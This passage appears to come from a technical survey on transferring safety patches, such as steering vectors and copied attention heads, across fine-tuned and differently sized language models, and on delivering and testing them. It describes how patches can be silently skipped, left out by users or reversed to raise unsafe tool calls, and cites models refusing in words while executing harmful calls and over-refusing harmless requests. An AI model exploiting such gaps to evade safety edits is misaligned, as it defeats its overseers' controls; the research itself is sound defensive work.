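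Choosing the wrong heads can make the fault worse. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) switched off a set of heads in Gemma-2-2B that respond to false statements, and sycophancy rose from 28% to 81%. Accuracy on factual questions barely changed (69% to 70%), so a general test would not have caught the damage. Pandey also compared Llama-3.1-70B with Llama-3.3-70B, which has the same pretrained weights but newer post-training. Sycophancy was 39% in the older model and 3.5% in the newer one, but removing the sycophancy direction raised it by 10.5 points in the older model and 27 in the newer one. Pandey concludes that the heads survived the update. However, the paper's overlap figures compare sycophancy heads with lying heads within each model, so they don't show how much the two models' lists of heads overlap.

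Replacing the outputs of the heads Pandey studied with their averages had a clear effect in a 7-billion-parameter model but not in the 70-billion-parameter models. Pandey attributes this to other heads being able to do the same work. A short list of factors may therefore be less effective in large models, even when applied to the source model.

How closely two models appear to agree also depends on the measure. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) studied six safety guards, which are models fine-tuned to label text as safe or unsafe, and looked for the heads that pick out a short unsafe passage in a long document. When all the heads were ranked by how well they do this, the correlation between each guard's ranking and that of the model it came from was 0.75 to 0.96. But the overlap of the top heads, counted as heads on both lists divided by heads on either, was only 0.09 to 0.47, which means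 that two lists of equal length share about 17% to 64% of their entries. This overlap is the relevant figure for a patch that edits only the top few heads. Chen, Wu and Hu selected heads separately for each guard in their own fix.

### Evidence that components move

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) report less encouraging results in *Navigating by Old Maps*. They mapped the important components of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B repeatedly during fine-tuning and found that the attention parts of the map changed a great deal, while the feed-forward parts stayed fairly stable. This happened even on a task the model could already do well. On an arithmetic task, training only the components that an early map marked as important worked no better than training the same number of random ones. Choosing the components from a map made after fine-tuning worked better.

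The disagreement with Prakash and colleagues comes partly from how Chen, Chen and colleagues measure change. They add up the changes in every connection's effect, so a group of heads that keeps its role but doubles in strength counts as having changed. They also trained on the task they were mapping, while Prakash and colleagues took Goat and FLoat, which were trained on arithmetic, and tested them on a task about boxes. A medical fine-tune would therefore probably disturb the refusal heads less than training aimed at refusal itself.

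The type of training may matter less than one would expect. Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, studied how models learn to follow evidence in the prompt by comparing nine training runs from one checkpoint, using three kinds of post-training. Imitation of good answers and learning from preferred answers were the two kinds that clearly improved this ability, and both largely used the heads that already supported it in the starting model.

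### Copying 17 heads from the original model

In August 2026, one researcher used cross-model patching to repair a harmful fine-tune. The recipient was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a LoRA adapter trained on bad medical advice, and the donor was the same model without the adapter. The work was exploratory, and the researcher trusts the direction of each result more than its size.

The model has 784 attention heads, and the researcher cut each feed-forward block into eight slices. Heads and slices together made 1,008 units, and the researcher used the adapter's weights to pick 200 for testing. The researcher copied each of these across on its own and scored it on how far it moved the model towards safe answers to multiple-choice medical questions. A second test, on ARC-Easy's school science questions, screened out units that changed the model more generally. The researcher then built up a set one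 unit at a time, keeping a unit only if the medical score rose and the science score stayed within a limit.

The search stopped at 17 heads, all in layers 12 to 19. A language model then judged written answers to 36 new medical questions without knowing which method had produced each answer.

| Method | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| Bad-advice model | 3 | 4 | 29 |
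| Copy 17 heads | 27 | 8 | 1 |
| Three safe examples in the prompt | 23 | 4 | 9 |
| Remove a single direction | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Safety instruction in the prompt | 10 | 3 | 23 |

Every method in the table kept full marks on ARC-Easy. Few-shot prompting, which here means putting three examples of safe answers in the prompt, did surprisingly well given that it needs no access to the model's internals. With only 36 questions, the difference between 27 and 23 safe answers could easily be due to chance, but the difference between 1 and 9 unsafe answers is less likely to be.

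The single direction was the average difference between the two models' activations on medical prompts. Removing it helped, but much less than copying the heads. In a separate test on 15 questions, adding it to the original model lowered the number of safe answers from 14 to 9, while adding a random direction of the same size lowered it to 12. So the direction accounts for at most part of the behaviour. Copying the 17 heads was not fully specific to medicine either, because it also shifted the model's preference for correct answers on the science questions, by about half as much as on the medical ones. Copying 17 random units barely changed that preference.

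The researcher repeated the search on a bad-advice version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At first it stopped after five units and achieved little, because the limit on the science score, tuned on Qwen, was too strict for Llama. With a looser limit, the search found 14 units, and safe answers rose from 3 to 19 out of 30, compared with 24 for the original Llama model. The search procedure worked on both model families, but it produced a new list of units for Llama. Nobody tested the 17 Qwen heads on a second Qwen fine-tune.

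Both experiments used one random seed and LoRA adapters, and the researcher doubts that the method would work on a model whose original weights had changed. Copying heads from the original model also makes the derivative more like the original, which could remove skills it gained from fine-tuning, such as a hospital model's ability to read radiology reports. The experiments didn't test for this because their fine-tunes had no useful skill to lose. ARC-Easy scores don't show whether such skills survive, because the original model already did well on that benchmark.

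### From copied activations to fixed factors

A provider could not distribute the 17-head repair as a small file, because the original model has to run alongside the derivative on every prompt, which takes extra memory and computation. A deployer who has the original model and doesn't need the fine-tuning could use the original instead. The researcher suggests writing the repair into the derivative's weights, but has not built that version.

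Attention head reweighting, the method of Oikarinen and colleagues, would fit the list into about 2 kilobytes, but it does something different. For a prompt x, the two edits change a head's output to

copying: o_donor(x)

reweighting: (1 + β)·o_recipient(x)

Copying supplies a new output for each prompt, whereas reweighting multiplies the derivative's own head output by a single number, β. Suppose that on a question about chest pain, a head in the original model writes 5 units towards "see a doctor", while the same head in the derivative writes 1 unit towards "see a doctor" and 3 towards "rest at home". Setting β to 5 restores the 5 units towards "see a doctor" but also raises "rest at home" to 15. No value of β gives the original output, and the best compromise will differ from one question to the next.

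The fault may lie outside the heads. The researcher describes the bad-advice adapter as a change to the feed-forward blocks. If it changed nothing else, the 17 heads have identical weights in both models and produce different outputs only because they receive different inputs. Gupta, Zhang and Jin tested a similar possibility by copying the pretrained model's weights for the hint-following heads into the tuned model. They copied the output weights and the query weights, which help decide which tokens a head reads, and the tuned model followed hints about as often as before. They also studied two other models, Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, each saved before and after a final stage of reinforcement learning. Swapping the attention patterns of six layers below the main hint-reading heads between a model's two versions moved each version 61–73% of the way to the other's sensitivity to hints. A patch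 limited to the heads where the behaviour shows up could miss the layers that control it.

Fixed factors also scale helpful and harmful signals alike. When Gupta and colleagues cut attention to the hint to a tenth in every layer of Gemma-2-2B, they removed 75% of the errors that wrong hints caused and 76% of the benefit of correct ones. Turning heads down too far can also produce confusion that resembles a refusal. In an example from *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025), as more of a Qwen model's safety heads were switched off, it increasingly answered a harmful request with "I'm sorry, but I'm not sure what you mean by". A test that only checks for an apology would count this response as safe.

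No study found so far directly tests whether fixed head factors work across derivatives. To test this, a researcher could learn the factors on a source model, apply them unchanged to several fine-tunes, and compare the results with those from factors learned on each fine-tune and from the same factors shuffled among the heads. Until someone runs this experiment, a provider would do better to send the head list with the training examples, so that each recipient can learn its own factors. This would still leave recipients some work, as in SPECTRA, where the refusal direction carried over but the layer and strength needed tuning.

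## Translating a patch for a model of another size or family

A list of attention heads is of little use outside the family it came from, because a model with different layers and heads has no counterpart to head 6 of layer 15. A direction can work in a wider range of models, but someone has to translate it first, because the recipient may have a different width and will use the dimensions of its residual stream differently. A provider faces this problem when it has fixed a fault in its small model and wants the same fix in its large one.

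### Fitting a map between two models

The usual method is to run both models on the same harmless texts and record each model's activations at one chosen layer. The developer then fits a linear map that predicts the recipient's activation from the source model's:

h_R ≈ W·h_S + b

Here the matrix W and the offset b are the same for every text. If the map takes 4,096 numbers to 5,120, W has about 21 million entries, too many for a few thousand texts to determine. Researchers therefore use ridge regression, which minimises the prediction error plus a penalty on large entries.

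A steering vector is the difference between two activations (or two averages), so the offset cancels:

(W·h⁺ + b) − (W·h⁻ + b) = W·(h⁺ − h⁻)

The developer sends the direction through W alone, rescales the result to length one, and chooses a new strength for the recipient.

Suppose each model's activations have just two numbers, and three harmless texts give these values.

| Text | Source model | Recipient |
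|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | (1, 3) |
| 2 | (1, 0) | (1, 4) |
| 3 | (0, 1) | (3, 3) |

From text 1 to text 2, the source model's first number rises by 1 and the recipient's second number rises by 1. From text 1 to text 3, the source model's second number rises by 1 and the recipient's first rises by 2. So the recipient has the same information with the positions swapped and the source's second number doubled, plus an offset of (1, 3). A source direction of (0.6, 0.8) becomes (1.6, 0.6), or (0.94, 0.35) at length one. Adding the offset by mistake would give (2.6, 3.6), which points 34° away from the correct direction.

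The choice of texts matters too. If text 3 instead gives (2, 0) in the source model and (1, 5) in the recipient, the source model's second number is zero in every text. The data then don't show how to translate that number, and ridge regression sets its entries in W to zero. The direction (0.6, 0.8) becomes (0, 0.6). Rescaling this to (0, 1) hides the loss, because the result is as long as the correct direction would be, but it points 69° away from it.

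Edits that measure an activation before changing it, such as scaling edits and the switched edits in conditional activation steering, need a second map. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) translates steering directions as above, but for probes it fits a map M from the recipient back to the source model and multiplies the probe by M's transpose. In the example with the original three texts, this turns (0.6, 0.8) into (0.4, 0.6), which is 36° away from the direction used for adding. A developer who used one translated vector to both measure and change the activation in a scaling edit would measure the wrong component.

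### Early results

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, give a reason to expect a linear map to work. Two models that use the same tokenizer and learn from the same data may learn largely the same features, with each model storing them in its own smaller space. A linear map can then connect the two spaces. In one test, they used such a map to transfer a vector for talking about dogs from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to the 9-billion-parameter version. The larger model then continued an unrelated passage by mentioning a dog-catcher and fleas.

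The argument is weaker for models from different families, which usually have different tokenizers and training data. It is also limited when the recipient model is wider, because a map from 4,096 numbers to 5,120 can reach at most a 4,096-dimensional part of the larger space.

Oozeer and colleagues (2025) translated two safety edits, one for refusal and one for removing a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger in the prompt sets off. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Oozeer's team used models of up to 3 billion parameters and trained each map on data from the task itself. To repeat this for a backdoor, a developer would need suitable examples before fitting the map.

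Other results were less encouraging. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) moved vectors that control the output language from the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model to the 2-billion-parameter one. The translated vectors worked 1% of the time for Bulgarian and 2% for Czech, compared with 31% and 42% for the smaller model's own vectors. Vectors for languages that are more common in web text transferred better, which fits the example above, since a map learns little about a direction that its training texts rarely activate.

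Agarwal (2026) reported more success in *Cross-architecture steering transfer in language models*. According to Armstrong and colleagues' summary, steering transferred between architectures for most concepts in models above roughly 1.7 billion parameters, but worked less well in smaller ones.

### Which texts the map needs

Armstrong and colleagues ran the largest test in November 2026, using 11 chat models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They translated a refusal direction between 100 ordered pairs of models and measured its effect as a fraction of the effect of the recipient's own direction. Sinii and colleagues used the same scale for reasoning vectors. The table shows how much the results depended on the texts used to fit the map.

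| Texts used to fit the map | Effect recovered |
|---|---|
| Grade-school maths problems only | 2% |
| 5,400 ordinary questions from nine fields | 54% |
| Those questions plus harmful and harmless instructions from other datasets | 88% |
| Those questions plus 16 harmful and 16 harmless instructions | 102% |

Random directions recovered at most 1% of the effect. Once the map's texts included the extra instructions, it made no difference whether the two models came from the same family, and a direction from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model recovered 101% of the effect in the 70-billion-parameter one. Even the two smallest recipients, both below Agarwal's threshold, reached 97% and 102%.

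Armstrong and colleagues also derived a score that estimates whether the map's texts are adequate. Let X hold the source model's activations on those texts, one per row, after subtracting their average, and let λ be the ridge penalty. For a steering vector v, written as a row, the coverage score is

c = ‖v·S‖ / ‖v‖, where S = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀX

Multiplying by S keeps the parts of v along which the texts vary a lot and shrinks the rest. In the two-dimensional example with text 3 replaced, c is 0.6 for a small λ because S keeps only the first number of (0.6, 0.8). For refusal, maps with a score of at least 0.95 recovered 99% of the effect on average, and maps below 0.8 recovered 4%. The score uses only the source model's activations, so a provider can calculate it before working with any recipient. But it doesn't show which recipients will respond best to a given map.

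These results don't yet amount to a working patch. Armstrong and colleagues measured the effect of adding the translated direction by counting refusals of harmless requests, which a safety patch should keep low. They also used the recipient's own direction to set the strength. The translated direction triggered refusal about as well as the recipient's own, so it would probably also cause false refusals if applied to every request.

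Syed (2026) found a contrary result when translating a direction for misaligned behaviour across four model families with ridge regression. The translated direction changed behaviour, but random directions changed it about as much. Poor coverage in the texts could be the cause, but nobody has repeated the test with better-chosen ones. Until someone does, the success with refusal is weak evidence that translation works for other kinds of fault.

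### Translating through a shared dictionary

A crosscoder offers another route. It is a network trained on the activations of two models at once, which learns a long list of features and, for each feature, one vector in each model. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, trained one on 100 million pairs of activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, with 131,072 features. To translate a Llama steering vector, they find the shared features whose Llama vectors are closest to it and average the matching Qwen vectors:

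v_Qwen = Σᵢ sᵢ·qᵢ / Σᵢ sᵢ

Here qᵢ is feature i's vector in Qwen, and sᵢ is the cosine similarity between the steering vector and the feature's vector in Llama.

They tried this with vectors for sycophancy, evil and hallucination, none of which closely matched any single feature (the highest cosine similarities were 0.38, 0.35 and 0.26). With the translated sycophancy vector, Qwen flattered the user in much the same way as the steered Llama model. The evidence is a comparison of sample replies, with no success rate to compare with the linear maps.

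The dictionary can also help identify features that have no counterpart in the other model. Jiralerspong and Bricken reserve some features for one model, and they found one in Qwen that controls alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Many of the reserved features had no similar effect in the other model, even when transferred with a directly fitted linear map. A fault that depends on such a feature needs a fix made for that model. Training a crosscoder on 100 million pairs is hard to justify for a single patch, though someone who already has a crosscoder could reuse it.

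### PRISM: reducing unsafe tool calls in larger models

In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) tested translation on a fault that a provider might want to fix. Models that can use tools sometimes refuse a harmful request in words but carry it out anyway. In one test case, a company asks for a filter that rejects job applicants who went to public school or live in poor neighbourhoods. Bonás and colleagues counted a response as unsafe if it proposed a valid tool call that would change something and advance the harmful request, whatever the accompanying text said.

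To find the direction in the smaller model, they collected four responses to each of 35 scenarios in five languages and recorded z, the fraction that were unsafe. They then averaged the activations h at the end of each prompt, weighted by how far z was from its average z̄:

v = average of (z − z̄)·h

They computed this for each language, added the results and scaled the sum to length one. The direction points towards unsafe calls, so a safety patch subtracts it.

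Bonás and colleagues fitted each map on 1,024 harmless tool-use prompts. Before the regression, they compressed both models' activations to the 256 directions in which they varied most. This kept only 24% of the direction's squared length for Qwen, 59% for Ministral and 42% for Llama, so the coverage scores were at most 0.49, 0.77 and 0.65. Armstrong and colleagues found that refusal directions barely transferred at such scores. The directions that Bonás and colleagues translated still had an effect, perhaps because the team tuned the strength to the translated direction in each recipient model.

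The patch's strength was chosen in trials on 17 further scenarios. Settings that lowered the recipient's accuracy on legitimate tool tasks by more than 5 points were excluded. The table shows the results on 40 new scenarios, with 800 responses per model before and after the patch.

| Source → recipient | Unsafe before | Unsafe after | Change | Legitimate tool tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3, 8B → 14B | 18.6% | 10.9% | −7.65 points | −0.8 points |
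| Llama-3.1, 8B → 70B | 48.4% | 13.0% | −35.15 points | No change |
| Qwen3.5, 9B → 27B | 1.0% | – | No strength selected | – |

The changes differ slightly from the gaps between the percentages because some responses had no usable label. The 95% intervals ran from −12.6 to −1.9 points for Ministral and from −46.5 to −23.2 for Llama. The larger Qwen model made no relevant tool calls in its 340 tuning responses, so there was nothing to reduce and the procedure chose a strength of zero. When Bonás and colleagues added the direction instead of subtracting it, that model's unsafe calls rose from 0% to 76%. The direction therefore carried over to Qwen, but no one has tested whether it can reduce unsafe calls there.

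#### Comparison with the larger models' own directions

Bonás and colleagues also computed a direction in each larger model from that model's own responses, and neither this direction nor the translated one was clearly better. In Llama-3.1-70B, the model's own direction cut unsafe calls by 29.9 points, slightly less than the translated direction. In Ministral-3-14B, it cut them by only 2.8 points at the strength that the tuning procedure chose. At the strength used for the translated direction, it cut them by 10.5 points, more than the translated direction did, but performance on legitimate tool tasks fell by 3.4 points.

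A harder problem is that one of the control directions also had a large effect. Three random directions changed the larger models' unsafe calls by at most 1.6 points. But Bonás and colleagues also computed a direction after shuffling the labels between scenarios, which should have removed its connection with unsafe behaviour. In Llama-3.1-70B, subtracting this shuffled direction still cut unsafe calls by 17.6 points, half as much as subtracting the translated one. Adding the shuffled direction raised unsafe calls by 46.5 points, compared with 27.5 for the translated one.

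There was only one shuffle, and the scenarios fell into 33 groups of related requests, so some of the original pattern may have survived by chance. A weighted average of real activations also tends to point in directions where the model's activations vary most, and the later layers may respond more strongly to a push in those directions than to a random one. Either way, part of the translated direction's effect in Llama may have little to do with safety.

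A direction based on whether the model called any tool did nearly as well as the translated one in Llama (−28.4 points) and better in Ministral (−10.3). In the three smaller models, this direction was almost identical to the one for unsafe calls, with cosine similarities above 0.99. The patch may therefore work mainly by making the model less likely to call tools when a request is harmful. That would still be useful, and Llama-3.1-70B handled legitimate tool tasks as well as before.

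#### Disagreement among the judges

Language models supplied all the labels, and no human checked them. The main results use labels from DeepSeek V4 Flash. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.5 also judged all 952 responses from Llama-3.1-70B that contained a relevant call, and they disagreed on 59% of them.

| Judge | Unsafe before | Unsafe after | Change in points | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
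| Claude | 53.6% | 15.0% | −38.6 | 72% |
| DeepSeek | 48.4% | 13.0% | −35.2 | 73% |
| Grok | 18.3% | 5.9% | −12.4 | 68% |

The patch reduced the number of responses labeled unsafe by about 70% according to all three judges, even though Grok applied a much stricter standard than the other two. The relative reduction is therefore more trustworthy than the reduction in percentage points, though it would still be wrong if all three judges made the same mistakes.

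### Matching layers

A developer also has to decide which layer of the recipient corresponds to the source model's layer. The simplest rule is to match relative depth, so layer 18 of 36 goes with layer 32 of 64. Armstrong and colleagues worked at half depth in every recipient except Qwen2.5-72B, whose own refusal direction had no effect at half depth but worked at three quarters.

Bonás and colleagues chose each model's layer separately, picking the one where a probe best predicted unsafe calls. The matched layers were 18 of 32 and 40 of 64 for Qwen, 21 of 34 and 20 of 40 for Ministral, and 26 of 32 and 78 of 80 for Llama. The two Llama layers are far from equal in relative depth, at about 81% and 98% of the way through their models. The Qwen choices are less reliable because the smaller model gave only two unsafe responses among the 2,560 used to choose its layer.

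A layer in one model may correspond to several layers in another. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, trained a network to predict the activations at all of one model's layers from those at all of another's, for 42 ordered pairs of models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Early layers mostly corresponded to early layers and late to late, but each layer drew on a band of neighbouring layers in the other model. Predictions got worse when they restricted each layer to a single partner or used the same layer weights for every prompt.

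They then tested whether edits to refusal behaviour would transfer. On one of their three test sets, the edits had the intended effect on an average of 54% of requests when both models came from the same family, and 39% when they didn't. Results varied widely between families. Transfers between Llama models worked 81% of the time, but transfers between Qwen2.5 models worked only 26% of the time, which is below the 39% average for models from different families. Whether two models share a family is therefore a poor predictor of whether a patch will transfer between them. The method also has to run its maps on every token, so it can't reduce a patch to one small vector.

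### When translation is worth the trouble

All these methods need the recipient's activations, which rules out models that a developer can reach only through an API. Most also need the recipient's test results. Bonás and colleagues used the larger model's unsafe responses to choose the layer, and its behaviour on 17 scenarios to set the strength. Anyone with this access can usually compute the recipient's own direction, so a translated patch should be judged by whether it works better than that direction.

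For refusal, translating a direction has no clear advantage over building a new one in the recipient model. Armstrong and colleagues built a direction in the recipient from the same 16 harmful and 16 harmless instructions. It achieved 97% of the reference effect, against 103% for the translated direction, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped. Building a new direction requires no source model or map, and the only labels it requires are the prompts' categories, which the developer already knows.

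Translation is more useful when labels are hard to get. Armstrong and colleagues also translated a direction that separates correct from incorrect answers to science questions. When the map's training texts included unlabelled questions and candidate answers, the translated direction worked about as well as one found using 25 labelled questions in the recipient. They used it only to score answers and did not test whether adding it would make a model more accurate.

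Translating a patch may also help when the recipient model rarely shows the fault, since there are then few bad responses to learn from. In the test that raised unsafe calls in Qwen3.5-27B, the model's own direction added 0.9 points and the translated direction added 76, although the translated direction was applied at twice the strength setting. However, a patch is also less necessary in a model that rarely shows the fault.

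A provider with several model sizes could translate a patch to the original model of each size, then copy the result to that model's fine-tunes, whose coordinates still largely match the original's. Nobody has tested the two steps together. Anyone who tries should compute a fresh direction from the same prompts and a shuffled-label direction, tune the strength of each separately, and use the translated patch only if it beats both.

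## Delivering the patch and testing each recipient

A steering vector is a list of numbers with no record of how to use it. The recipient needs to know which layer and tokens to apply it to and at what strength, and needs software that can make the edit. They also need a test of whether the edit has fixed the fault in their own model.

### What the file has to contain

People already share vectors as files, and their notes include settings that a recipient could easily miss. jukofyork, who publishes writing-style vectors on Hugging Face, released one set with a default strength of 0.5 instead of the 1.0 used in earlier files. The vectors in *GLM 5 control vectors* work properly only with a companion "debias" vector at a strength of exactly 1.0, because their maker calibrated them with that vector already applied. The maker of *constraint-carrier*, a set of directions for small Qwen3 models,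 found that directions computed from last-token activations were nearly perpendicular to those computed from the maximum over all tokens, with a median angle of about 88°.

Layer numbering can also cause mistakes. Each *constraint-carrier* file has one more row than the model has layers, presumably because row 0 holds the token embeddings. If so, row 20 corresponds to the output of the twentieth layer. llama.cpp, a popular program for running compressed models on ordinary computers, counts layers from zero and adds its vector number 20 to the output of the twenty-first. Someone who copied row 20 into vector 20 would therefore apply the patch one layer late. The same shift considerably weakened SPECTRA's edit against one attack.

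A patch file for Qwen3-8B could contain the following.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Source model | Repository name, revision, and a digest of the weights |
| Place | Residual stream after the 20th layer, counting from 1 |
| Edit | Add the vector; 4,096 numbers at 32-bit precision |
| Strength | 2.0 times the unit direction; typical activation length at that layer |
| Tokens | Every token after the user's prompt |
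| Chat template | Full text, including any system prompt |
| Precision | Tested with 16-bit and 4-bit weights |
| Expected results | Attack success, false refusals and general accuracy, with and without the patch |
| Off switch | The setting that disables the patch, or a link to the original weights |

The digest is a short code computed from the model file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. A repository's name is not enough to identify the model, because the contents can change while the name stays the same. *Vivy1*, a small release with a vector for Gemma 4, identifies its base model by digest. The patch file should also carry a signature so that recipients can check who made it.

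The file should include the typical activation length because edit strengths aren't directly comparable across models. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) measured the strength at which a vector has half its full effect in chat, and found 4.8 for Llama-3.1-8B and 2,320 for Gemma-3-12B. Across six combinations of model and edit, dividing the strength by the typical length of the model's activations narrowed the range from 479-fold to 22-fold. This gives a much better starting point for a recipient, but the strength still needs tuning.

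### What serving software supports

llama.cpp can apply a steering vector, which it calls a control vector, without any extra software. Debian's *llama-server* manual page lists options for the vector file, its strength and the range of layers, all of which the deployer sets when starting the server. To change the strength, the deployer has to restart it. llama.cpp added the feature to Qwen3.5 and the remaining models that lacked it in release b8416.

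The code change that added control vectors to llama.cpp, *llama : add support for control vectors*, checks that a vector is as wide as the model's residual stream but doesn't check which model it came from. A vector from Llama-3.1-8B would load into Qwen3-8B without an error, since both models are 4,096 wide. llama.cpp can apply several vectors together, but according to jukofyork, versions from before late June 2024 could silently load only the first. A deployer who listed a style vector before a safety patch might have been running the model without the patch.

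The code adds the same vector at every token of every request. Users can't opt out, which is useful for a safety fix. But unlike conditional activation steering, the code can't limit the vector to certain requests, so any refusal patch it delivers is unconditional and causes many false refusals. A deployer who wants a more selective patch would have to embed it in the weights, as SPECTRA does, and then compress the model.

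Companies that serve many users at once often use vLLM, an open-source server built for speed. Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *vLLM Hook v1* that it has no built-in way to edit activations. Their plug-in, from IBM, reads a configuration file that gives the steering method, strength, layers and location of the vector. They propose using it as a patch, so that a provider who discovers a fault in a running service could fix it "on-the-fly" instead of taking the model down to retrain it. They also expect developers to share configuration files. Their example file identifies its model only by repository name, so it would need most of the fields in the table above before someone else could use it safely.

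vLLM's speed creates two technical problems for an edit. It stores the residual stream as two separate lists of numbers, which it adds together later. *VERS* (2026) describes a hook that edits their sum. For a plain added vector it makes no difference which list receives it, but an edit that measures a component before changing it will get the wrong value if it reads only one.

The other problem is that vLLM records the sequence of operations on the graphics card and replays it without running the Python code again. The replay can skip an ordinary Python hook, and the model then answers unpatched with no error message. Ko and colleagues avoid this by building the edit into the recording. *Language Model Security Modules* (2026) describes two further protections, designed for a monitor that reads activations. The server refuses a request if the monitor's code did not run, and vLLM cannot reuse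 a recording made without the monitor. A safety patch needs both protections, because users could not tell that it was off.

### Speed and batching

Adding a vector takes very little arithmetic, but the software around it still takes time. Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *EasySteer*, measured this delay with their own extension of vLLM, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model with 28 layers. They used vectors of zeros so the answers stayed the same length. The table shows the loss of speed on answers of up to 2,048 tokens.

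| Edit | One request at a time | Many requests in a batch |
|---|---|---|
| One layer | 13.6% | 4.2% |
| All layers | 16.2% | 6.5% |
| Three vectors at all layers | 23.0% | 9.4% |

Xu and colleagues report that a model using several vectors runs at 81–91% of normal speed, but that range covers only batched requests. For single requests with answers of up to 128 tokens, three vectors cut the speed by 34%. The percentage slowdown should be smaller for larger models, because each pass takes longer and the hook's fixed delay is a smaller share of it.

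Batching affects speed far more than the edit itself does. Servers process many users' requests together, but older steering libraries do this badly or not at all. On the same task with edits at all layers, EasySteer produced 7,074 tokens per second, compared with 653 for pyreft and 317 for repeng. EasyEdit2 could handle only one request at a time.

A shared batch also makes it harder to patch some requests and not others. *vLLM-Lens*, a plug-in for research on large models, tracks where each request begins and ends in the batch and adds the vector only to requests that specify it. It works across several machines, and its developers have run it on models of up to a trillion parameters. Their measured slowdown of about 20% was for reading activations, not steering.

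Per-request control is convenient for experiments but risky for a safety fix, because a user who can set the option can leave the patch out. The deployer should apply the patch on the server and reject requests that try to change it. Caching can also cause errors if only some requests are patched. Servers often save the computations for a prompt's opening and reuse them for later requests that begin the same way, so an edit that acts on prompt tokens could affect an unpatched request or be missing from a patched one.

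### Edits already in circulation

Most of the vectors people share for llama.cpp change writing style. The GLM-5 set includes vectors for optimism versus nihilism, compassion versus sadism, and simple versus ornate language. Some sound relevant to safety, but their maker offers them for creative writing. The *constraint-carrier* directions are research material. Their maker says they do not transfer between models and warns users not to deploy them as a guardrail. *Vivy1* had 11 downloads in the month before its page was saved.

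No provider appears to have published an activation edit as a safety fix for derivatives of its models. The closest thing to one is in EasySteer's library of ready-made vectors and examples, which covers refusal, jailbreak resistance and toxicity. In one demonstration, a model that had been willing to write a story about a consensual romantic encounter refuses after steering. This shows that the vector can control the model's behavior, but it doesn't repair a known fault in a named model. The refusal edits that people distribute most often are abliterated builds, which remove refusal.

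### Finding the affected derivatives

A provider distributing a patch would start from the base-model tags on Hugging Face. It has to follow them through every generation, and one missing tag can hide a whole branch. Most of IBM's Granite derivatives descend from two fine-tunes, and if the more widely copied one had no tag, IBM would miss at least 64 models. The tag also names a repository but not a revision, so it doesn't show which version of the source model the maker used.

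The weights themselves give better evidence. If A and B are the same matrix in two models, their similarity is

cos(A, B) = Σ AᵢⱼBᵢⱼ / (‖A‖·‖B‖)

where the sum runs over all the entries. Fine-tuning usually makes small changes to each weight, so a derivative should score close to 1 against its source. Two separately trained models should score close to zero. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 with independent entries that average zero, chance alone produces values of around 1/4,096, or 0.0002. If the maker merged a LoRA adapter into the model, subtracting one matrix from the other leaves a matrix of low rank, apart from rounding, which identifies the method as well as the parent.

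This is practical on a large scale because the provider needs to download only one attention output matrix from each model. For all 1,966 direct fine-tunes of Qwen3-8B, those matrices total about 66 gigabytes, compared with about 31 terabytes for the full models. For merges that stack layers from different models, the provider has to compare every layer with every other. For a distilled model, the comparison finds the student's own ancestor, which is the one that matters for a patch.

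Cosine similarity doesn't show which of two models came first, and someone could hide a model's origin from this test by renumbering the positions in its residual stream, which would bring the similarity close to zero. Renumbering leaves a matrix's singular values unchanged, so comparing those would still reveal the match. Neither method can find a model that a company keeps on its own servers. For those models, the provider can only publish the patch and leave deployers to check whether it applies.

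### An acceptance test for one recipient

Suppose a hospital runs a medical fine-tune of Qwen3-8B and receives a patch that strengthens refusal. It should test the patch with the compression, chat template, system prompt and serving software it uses in practice.

The quickest check is whether the edit is running. If the patch adds 2 units along d at one layer, d·h at that layer must rise by exactly 2 in any model. A rise of zero means the hook never ran, and a rise of 4 means it ran twice. The hospital can then compare the patched and unpatched models on the tests below. The limits given are examples, and the tester should set the actual limits before seeing any results.

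| Test | Prompts | Condition for passing |
|---|---|---|
| The fault | 1,000 harmful requests, plain and with jailbreak text | Attack success is below the agreed limit |
| False refusals | 1,000 harmless medical requests, many with alarming words | Refusals rise by less than 3 points |
| Domain skill | 1,000 medical questions | Accuracy falls by less than 2 points |
| Random vectors | The harmful requests again, with five random vectors | The patch works much better than any of them |

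The harmless requests should come from the recipient's own field. A question about the lethal dose of paracetamol is routine in a hospital, but a general test set may contain nothing like it. A person needs to check the automatic grading, because the three language models that judged PRISM's results disagreed on most of the responses.

The random vectors must have the same length as the patch and act at the same layer. Pinto used at least five for each model. If the patch cuts attack success from 40% to 9% and the random vectors cut it to 35%, at most about 5 of the 31 points are due to general disturbance. If the random vectors cut it to 15% instead, the patch works mostly by disrupting the model. A vector computed from shuffled labels is a stricter control, as PRISM's results on Llama-3.1-70B showed.

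### How many prompts are enough

If a model fails on a fraction p of harmful requests, the chance that it passes n independent ones without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still compatible with a perfect score, at 95% confidence, is the p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 100 prompts, p is about 3%. The table extends the calculation to tests with some failures.

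| Prompts | Failures | Highest failure rate compatible with the result |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 3.0% |
| 100 | 1 | 4.7% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.3% |
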